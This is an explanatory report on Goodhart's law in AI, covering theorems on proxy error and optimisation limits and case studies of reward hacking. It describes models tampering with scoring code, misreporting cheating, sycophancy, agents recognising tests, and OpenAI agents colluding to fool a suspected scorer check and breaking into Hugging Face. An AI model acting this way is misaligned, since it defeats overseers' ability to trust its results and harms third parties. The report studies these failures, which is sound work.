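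Now suppose the error has a *heavy tail*, with a probability of 1/*x*³ of exceeding any *x* above 1. An error above 10 then has a probability of one in a thousand, whereas a goal of 5 or more has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. Almost every score above 10 therefore combines a large error with an ordinary goal. The expected goal is only about 0.3 among scores above 10, and about 0.03 among scores above 100. Moderate selection still helps, since the expected goal is about 1.3 among scores above 3.

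El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for several distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and name four regimes:

- **No Goodhart:** the metric remains informative among the top scorers, and the goal approaches its maximum.
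- **Benign:** the metric stops distinguishing between top scorers, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the goal approaches its minimum.

The 2024 paper uses "strong" more loosely, for any case in which further selection is harmful. In the 2025 terms, the main results are:

| Goal | Error | Result of ever harder selection |
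|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, with less variance than the goal | Goal keeps rising (benign) |
| Limited range | Exponential, independent | Goal levels off (weak) |
| Limited range | Heavy tail, independent | Goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection (weak) |
| Heavy tail | Thinner tail, independent | Goal keeps rising (no Goodhart) |
| Exponential | Heavy tail, with large errors where the goal is low | Goal falls to its minimum (strong) |

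When the error is independent of the goal, even a very heavy tail only cancels the benefit of selection, returning the goal to its average but not below it. Selection does harm only if the largest errors occur where the goal is low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst. Pushing the metric harder then lowers the expected goal without limit.

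The three-answer example is also in the strong regime, since quality ends at 0.4, the worst available. It has no heavy tail. Its largest error is only 0.24, but that is enough because the error belongs to the worst answer.

A lighter tail isn't always safer. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the goal's expected value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an error of a given size then implies an even lower value for the goal. So the tail's thickness is enough to tell whether pushing the metric does harm only if the error is unrelated to the goal, and in practice the two will often be related.

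These theorems mostly describe what happens in the limit of endless selection, and it is harder to say where harm begins. For a goal with a limited range and a heavy-tailed error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb that the fraction selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 is good enough to select the top 14% but not the top 1%, which would require a correlation of 0.99995. In another of their cases, where the goal was also heavy-tailed, harm would have begun at about one in 256 according to the rule, but it began only at about one in four million. In a third case, which they could only simulate, the goal rose, fell, and then rose again past its first peak as selection tightened, though they are cautious about the numbers.

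Feedback between a system and the people it serves is one likely source of heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users grow attached to whatever it has already shown them. They based the metric on the assumption that users were much less susceptible to this than they really were. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the correlation between metric and goal was 0.8. But the version with the best metric scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score was 56,539. The researchers do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

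### How much information a safe proxy needs

One way to avoid the turning point would be to build a proxy that could be optimised to any degree without causing harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information about people's preferences such a proxy would need to contain.

In this model, an agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever leads to the outcome with the highest proxy reward. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the results of two baseline agents. The first acts without any knowledge and does little good but also little harm, much like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. The second is highly capable and pursues an arbitrary objective. It rearranges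 the world to suit that objective, and probably leaves almost nothing that people value.

The theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must carry:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

For any outcome, there is some chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried. *Attainability* is the highest such chance for any single outcome. *D* is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability close to the score from pursuing an arbitrary objective. Roughly, *D* reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by attainability accounts for the designer not knowing which outcomes will be possible. If only one in a million is possible, the proxy has to rank about a million safe outcomes for the agent to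 find one it can reach.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive, but this depends heavily on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, an arbitrary-objective score of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, *D* is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. Developers already collect much more data than that. The paper gets a far larger figure for a coding agent by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the proxy must cover millions or billions of outcomes. A complete description of one outcome might well take terabytes, but picking out some safe outcome takes far fewer bits unless safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

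The theorem also assumes that an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about any other. Human preferences are more regular. Someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday, for example, will dislike one on Tuesday. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. The requirement then depends on how attainable each group is, and the paper argues that this could still be very low. Neither theorem establishes how far real preferences generalise, which is an empirical question.

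A proxy that fails this test may still be useful to an agent with less power to optimise. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". If some of the best uninformed ways of acting turn out better than others, then for any amount of information above zero, some proxy containing no more than that amount beats acting without knowledge when it is optimised to a suitably limited degree. Their model limits optimisation by penalising KL divergence from the uninformed starting point. In the three-answer example, the same reward raises quality by 0.1 with four samples but ruins it with 100.

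This result proves only that a suitable pair exists. It does not show whether a given proxy is useful, how large the benefit is, or how much optimisation is right.

### The case for a limit on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* combines several of these results into an argument that general-purpose AI needs a "principled limit" on optimisation. Its steps are:

1. No trained model satisfies its training objective exactly, because data, computing power and the model's own capacity are all limited. Nor does the objective capture exactly what its developers want. There is therefore always some gap between metric and goal.
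2. Whether hard optimisation helps or harms depends on how the tail of that gap compares with the tail of the goal.
3. In a general-purpose system the gap can grow in many directions that the metric does not constrain, so a thin tail is unlikely and harm is a plausible default.
4. Nobody can write the goal as a formula, so nobody can work out the tails or locate the turning point in advance.
5. A capable agent that has passed the turning point may resist correction, which could make the mistake irreversible.

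The paper therefore recommends that developers stop optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin, or limit the model's size so that it cannot optimise the metric any further.

The gap between a metric and its goal is hard to dispute, but it does not guarantee a point beyond which pushing the metric does harm, as normally distributed errors show.

The second step goes further than the theorems support. They cover particular distributions, as the paper acknowledges, and most assume that the error is independent of the goal. Under that assumption, when the error has heavy tails, pushing the metric hard returns the goal to its average rather than causing disaster. Disaster requires errors that are largest where the goal is low, and once errors depend on the goal, the thickness of the tail no longer reliably predicts the outcome.

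The paper's argument is weakest on general-purpose systems, where it argues that heavy tails are likely but doesn't measure any. Many small, independent errors add up to something close to a normal distribution, which is the benign case, so having more ways to go wrong is not enough to produce a heavy tail. That requires something more, such as a few directions in which errors can be enormous, or errors that reinforce one another, as in the simulated recommender. Both general-purpose and narrow systems may have these features, and the tail theorems contain no term for generality.

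Step four treats predicting the turning point and finding it as the same problem. Calculating it from theory before training starts may well be impossible. But developers can look for it during training with a held-out measure, and people can often judge the quality of an answer without being able to define quality in a formula. In the three-answer example, quality falls from 0.844 to 0.808 between four samples and ten. About 190 accurate ratings at each setting would make that drop twice as large as its standard error. Ratings could not distinguish four samples from five, but quality differs by less than 0.001 between them. Both reward-model studies found their peaks in essentially this way, by checking gold scores as the pressure increased. Gao and colleagues could also use the early part of the curve to predict how it would continue.

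It isn't yet known how well this works with people in place of the gold model; Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work. The approach would fail if behaviour that wrongly scores well on the metric also fooled the raters, as happened with the robot hand. Average ratings could also miss a failure that is very rare but very harmful. And if developers repeatedly use the same ratings to decide when to stop, they are to some extent optimising for those ratings too, although choosing among a few stopping points applies much less optimisation pressure than training does.

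The argument is more convincing for harm that people cannot safely observe. A held-out measure usually reveals a turning point only after the system has passed it. This does little harm when the system is only producing answers in a test environment, because the developer can go back to an earlier version of the model. An agent that acts in the world might do lasting damage or, if the fifth step is right, prevent its developers from going back. That risk would justify stopping while the held-out measure is still improving, but it does not determine how early to stop, and stopping too early gives up useful improvement. In the three-answer example, keeping the first sample avoids over-optimisation but gives up the whole improvement from 0.743 to 0.844.

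## What do AI systems do when they are trained to score well?

The reward-model experiments used systems that could only write answers. Newer systems also run programs and use software tools, so some of them can tamper with the scoring itself.

When a system scores well without doing what people wanted, there are three possible explanations, and more than one may apply. The metric may be faulty, so that something other than good work scores best. The system may have learned a habit in training that it repeats even when doing so doesn't raise its score. Or the system may be unable to do the task or to understand what people wanted.

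Each explanation can be tested with different evidence. To show that a metric is faulty, people can check whether the unwanted behaviour scores higher than the intended behaviour. If the system continues the behaviour when there is no reward to gain, or when its instructions forbid it, that is evidence of a habit. If inability is the cause, the behaviour should be common on tasks that are too hard for the system and rare on tasks it can do.

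### Coding agents and automatic tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 behaved when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested it on software and AI research. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code compared the program's output with a correct result it had calculated. o3's program found and returned the scorer's copy of that result, and disabled a function the scorer needed for accurate timing, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 redefined what it meant for two values to be equal so that its output would always match the right answer.

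o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST. On another, RE-Bench, the rate was more than 43 times higher, or about 30%, and on one of its tasks o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that this may be because RE-Bench showed the model the whole scoring function. The tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. These rates are probably too low. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, they found five real cases between them but agreed on only two.

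The scoring code was clearly faulty, since a program could exploit it, but the fault alone was not enough to cause cheating. The people METR paid to do the same tasks could also earn more by scoring well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. They did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

o3 could sometimes recognise that its cheating went against what people wanted. After it planned the graphics-chip cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably said that its actions were acceptable. METR also added various instructions to one task, including an instruction not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. o3 still planned to cheat in most of the runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs where the prompt presented the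 task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR thinks o3 could probably tell that the story was contrived.

METR's tests gave the model no reward, so any tendency to cheat had to come from earlier training or from the wording of the task. In many runs of one task, o3 wrote code to read the answers to a set of programming problems, although there were no answers to read. A faulty metric in that task can't explain this, because the shortcut had no chance of working, which suggests that the behaviour was a habit. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour, but it was unsure whether looking for non-existent answers is really cheating. The tests also don't show how much o3 cheated because the tasks were difficult.

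*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on hacking tasks with explicit limits and used another model to look for actions outside them. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. It is therefore hard to tell from a model's own account whether it understood that it was cheating.

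The institute found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. In one of the most striking cases, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model persisted to the point of running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, though it did no damage.

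Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Some of the rates below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

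| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so faults in the scenarios can't explain the nearly eightyfold gap between the best and worst models. Differences in training could explain it, but so could differences in ability, because a model that can't complete a task properly may be more likely to look for a way round it. To separate these explanations, testers would need to know how often each model could have succeeded without cheating, or compare cheating on tasks that every model can do.

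A model with a low rate on these scenarios may have a higher rate on others. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), an earlier version of the model at the top of the table attempted forbidden attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Those tests were simulated hacking exercises with the safeguards against such attacks switched off, whereas Gray Swan used ordinary tasks.

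What testers tell agents about the scoring may also affect whether they cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Vaid told the agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work.

Most of these measurements depend on a person or another model recognising cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its software detected, which removes false alarms but does not find cases the software missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but an agent might still find a shortcut that nobody planted.

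The rate of cheating in everyday use is harder to measure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints from users. An AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. People rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong, so these counts cannot give a rate.

### A model that pleased its users too much

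A system can sometimes raise its score by changing what it writes, without tampering with anything. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The model also endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

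OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

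An added reward can have this effect even if the original one stays the same. For example, the main reward might give a frank answer 10 points and a flattering one 8, while users' ratings add 5 points to the frank answer and 8 to the flattering one. The flattering answer then wins by 16 to 15, even though the main reward still scores the frank one higher.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the update had trained the model partly to win users' approval, so this trial was a poor check on whether the model was winning approval without giving good advice. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and trial results were positive.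 It later called this the wrong decision.

Inability fits worst of the three explanations. The previous version of the same model was less sycophantic, and OpenAI dealt with the problem by reverting to it. This is good evidence that the update caused the change, but not that the thumbs-up signal did, because OpenAI had made several changes at once. To isolate the signal's effect, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical versions, one with the signal and one without. The flattery was also a habit, in that the model flattered users in new conversations before they had given any rating. But the reward probably produced this habit fairly directly, unlike o3's search for answers that were not there.

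*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) classes sycophancy, long-windedness and excessive politeness as exploitation of surface features, which are qualities that go with high ratings but don't themselves make an answer good. Developers can now test for sycophancy separately. On Gray Swan's sycophancy benchmark, for example, Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rate was 17.0%.

### A legal model that stopped answering

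Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained a model on surface features. They took Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and gave it yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks, on subjects such as hearsay and consumer contracts. They then used reinforcement learning, with eight responses to each question. The reward was

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

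with each quantity measured in standard deviations from the original model's average, up to a limit of three. Whether the answer was correct made no difference. Sahoo and Shenk then tested the model on 320 new questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
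| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, and to zero on nine of them. Almost all of the loss came from questions the model no longer answered.

To check whether the reward tracked correctness, the researchers also recorded a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. They calculated the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window of training responses. By the end it was −0.020, so a response's score was essentially no guide to whether it was correct.

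But the correlation had been close to zero for most of training, so the metric was poor from the start rather than a good one that failed under pressure. That may be why there was no early improvement like the one in the reward-model experiments. On a smaller set of 84 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% within the first tenth of training.

The average true reward also understates the collapse, so a developer who tracked only that figure could easily have missed it. Before training, the model got 50% of the test questions right and 40% wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2% right and about 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.035. (These averages follow from the test results and are not in the paper.) The model had almost stopped answering, but its average fell by less than 0.07 because it had been near chance to begin with and unanswered questions scored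 zero.

Sahoo and Shenk call the behaviour strategic abstention, but they acknowledge that the model may simply have run out of space before giving an answer. It could write at most 256 tokens and was instructed to put the answer last. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which was more than would fit, and responses averaged 250 tokens by the second half of training. Testing the model with a higher limit, or asking for the answer first, would show whether it had learned to avoid committing itself or was just running out of space.

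The paper also offers a proof that never answering is the best strategy under this reward, but the proof shows only that including an answer doesn't change the reward when citations, legal terms and length stay the same. Abstaining scores higher only if responses with answers tend to be shorter, or if the answer takes up space that more text could have filled. Both were true here. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the average response late in training scored about 1.0.

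The metric was faulty by design, and this explains most of the result. There is much less evidence on whether the model also lost legal ability. It was right on 65.7% of the questions it answered, but it answered only about 35, so its real accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 49% to 79%. On the smaller test set, it answered only five questions and got one right. The study used one model and one training run, so the size of the effect could differ in other models or runs.

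The extra citations show how a second metric can fail along with the first. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses to the smaller test set, and all 12 passed an automatic check for plausible form. Five were *Boxx v. Long*, which suggests a memorised pattern. Only a search of a case database could show whether the cases exist.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research.

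The agents were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a target program and bring back a secret string as proof. Under the instructions, an agent could use only one specified weakness in the program and would fail if it used another route. But the scorer OpenAI used checked only the string, so an agent could pass without following the instructions.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to message one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the secret string for any task without breaking into the target. But a paper about the benchmark had led them to believe that the scorer would also check the record of their actions, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool a check that OpenAI had never put in place. About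 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By these labels, 97 of the 100 aimed to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 aimed to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 aimed to help other agents. METR didn't check the labels in detail.

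The agents often recognised that they were going beyond the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR sampled 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent did not take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but went on using the stolen credentials. Such restraint was rare, and of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

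Being unable to solve a task was an important trigger for cheating. The benchmark's creators estimate that they unintentionally made 30 to 40% of its tasks impossible to complete using the specified weakness. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes OpenAI's finding that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks. This imbalance may be partly because agents with solvable tasks finished sooner and had less time to find the board. Still, agents with impossible tasks could have reported failure instead of cheating.

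The faulty scorer only partly explains what the agents did. It would have accepted the calculated string, so they could have stopped after a few hours, but they went much further because of what they believed about the scoring. Because they believed somebody would check their methods, they looked for ways to defeat the check instead of following the rules. Wanting to pass doesn't fully explain their behaviour either, because some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others.

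Training may have contributed to both the persistence and the cooperation. OpenAI found that in May it had unintentionally set an agent an impossible task during training, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that the agent could not reach. The agent spent a long time looking for a way round the block. Within days, other agents in training were leaving notes asking one another for missing files. The research model trained while such message boards were in use. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

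The agents may also have copied what they saw other agents do. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These experiments were much simpler than the Hugging Face attack, but they show that cheating can spread quickly between agents without further training.

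METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One test would be to run the research model on solvable tasks alone and compare it with versions saved before the training runs in May. METR could not run new experiments on the model, and OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers too.

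## Why do benchmark scores mislead the people who choose and approve models?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could pass their test without breaking into the test's targets, so their scores would have been poor evidence of how well they could hack. A benchmark score can also mislead when the model does every task without cheating, because developers choose which scores to publish and the test may not measure what its name suggests.

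### Picking the best of many entries

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site scores the models from these votes, using the same kind of rule that reward models use to predict raters' choices.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, along with records of 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers could enter many unreleased versions of a model under other names, then publish a score only for the version they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions in the ranking between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 in the same period, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

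Picking the highest score is a case of regressional Goodhart, and it inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

expected overstatement of the best of *k* scores = c_k × σ

where c_k is the average of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. Singh and colleagues supplied a value for σ by entering the same model twice without telling the organisers. It scored 1,052 the first time and 1,069 the second, each with a margin of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked in between. If those are 95% margins, σ is about 10.7 points. The overstatements below follow from that figure and are not in the paper.

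| Versions entered | c_k | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 21 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24 points |

If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real. If true quality varied as much as the error, the highest-scoring of 27 versions would score about 30 points above the average version and actually be about 15 points better.

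The paper's own simulation is less useful because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena, the organisation behind the ranking, replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in that simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new visitors voted on the released model. The formula above gives the same 11 points if σ is about 5, so much of the disagreement is about how noisy the scores are. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It promised to mark some scores as "provisional" until they had received 2,000 new votes.

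Arena pointed out that the two scores for the identical models were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer benefits from that error when it keeps the higher score. Arena had first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, objected that this skipped the main point, since a company could still enter dozens of models and release the one that happened to score best.

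New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer tailoring the model to the voters. Arena said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to optimise for human preference. Arena then added the version that people could download. Developers who enter more models also collect more of the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 30% between them.

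The researchers trained a model with a fixed budget and varied how much of its training data came from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. The result is therefore weak evidence about the size of any gain in the public ranking, but it shows that training on one kind of prompt can raise a score much more than it raises general ability. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

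### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks based on real bugs that programmers fixed in open-source projects. For each task, the model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. It passes if its own change satisfies hidden tests.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after engineers had checked 1,699 candidate tasks and removed the faulty ones. In February 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. The most common fault was that the tests required details the description never mentioned, such as a particular function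 name. Other tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

The audit covered tasks chosen because a strong model had failed them, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But it still found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that could solve only the fair tasks would therefore score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Above that score, a model would increasingly need to guess what the tests required or already know it.

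OpenAI found evidence that models had been trained on some of the benchmark's tasks or fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled which release of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three reproduced fixes or descriptions they should not have seen, and Google's model needed only a task's identification number. This can happen without any developer cheating, because the projects are public and developers train on public code.

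OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks were meant to be longer and more realistic. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation by July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of the full set, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the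 projects' histories.

If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 10 points. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, while others required an unstated detail that a model could only guess or remember. Lax tests raise scores and strict ones lower them, so buyers can't correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount. These faults also affect scores by much more than the 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues attributed to luck at the top of SWE-bench Verified.

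### A broad name for a narrow test

Even a benchmark with sound tests and no leaks may measure something narrower than its name suggests. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If a test of "intelligence" has low construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant to how intelligent a model is. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for this problem. It warns that tasks that poorly represent the ability they are meant to measure can misdirect research and leave policies without good evidence. It also offers benchmark designers a checklist.

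One way to test validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. Scores on two tests of the same ability should agree closely (convergent validity), and those on tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). If a "reasoning" test agreed more closely with tests of general knowledge than with other reasoning tests, its name would probably be wrong. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this method to 56 AI benchmarks.

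SWE-bench Verified is named for software engineering, but all its tasks come from 12 projects written in Python. A company that builds phone apps may learn little from the score.

Benchmarks with broader names have bigger gaps between what the name suggests and what the test measures. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three benchmarks meant to measure whether AI can do valuable professional work. In February 2026, the best scores on the three were very different.

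| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly design, video and other media | 29 hours | 4% |

A manager who wanted to know whether AI could do professional work might have found any of these three figures. The scoring also differs, because APEX-Agents uses an AI grader with a rubric while people judge the other two. Each score may fairly summarise its own tasks, but it can mislead a buyer who treats it as a measure of work in general.

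### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes how the company tested the model, reports increased signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Such signs can be ordinary. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote "Hidden tests will check new behavior" while working on the task with the unmentioned parameter.

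A model's awareness of being tested matters most in safety tests, which are supposed to show how it behaves when it has no reason to think it is being checked. If a model breaks its rules in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, testers will see a rate of only 2%. If the next version behaves just as badly in use but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%, and the developer may report a fourfold improvement.

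These numbers are invented. Signs that a model recognises a test also don't prove that it behaves differently as a result. To find out, testers would have to give the model the same task with and without the clues that it is a test. Until they do, a good result from a model that often recognises tests is weaker evidence than the same result from one that doesn't.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes the stronger claim that models learn from an evaluation while they are taking it, without human intervention. This is mostly wrong for current methods, because a model keeps nothing from a test unless developers train it on the results. The essay is more convincing about organisations, because the companies and incentives that produce the models also shape the tests.

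### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to what buyers care about, which is whether a client would accept the work. They collected 240 projects in fields ranging from architecture and product design to video and data analysis. Most were jobs that freelancers had already been paid to do. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000.

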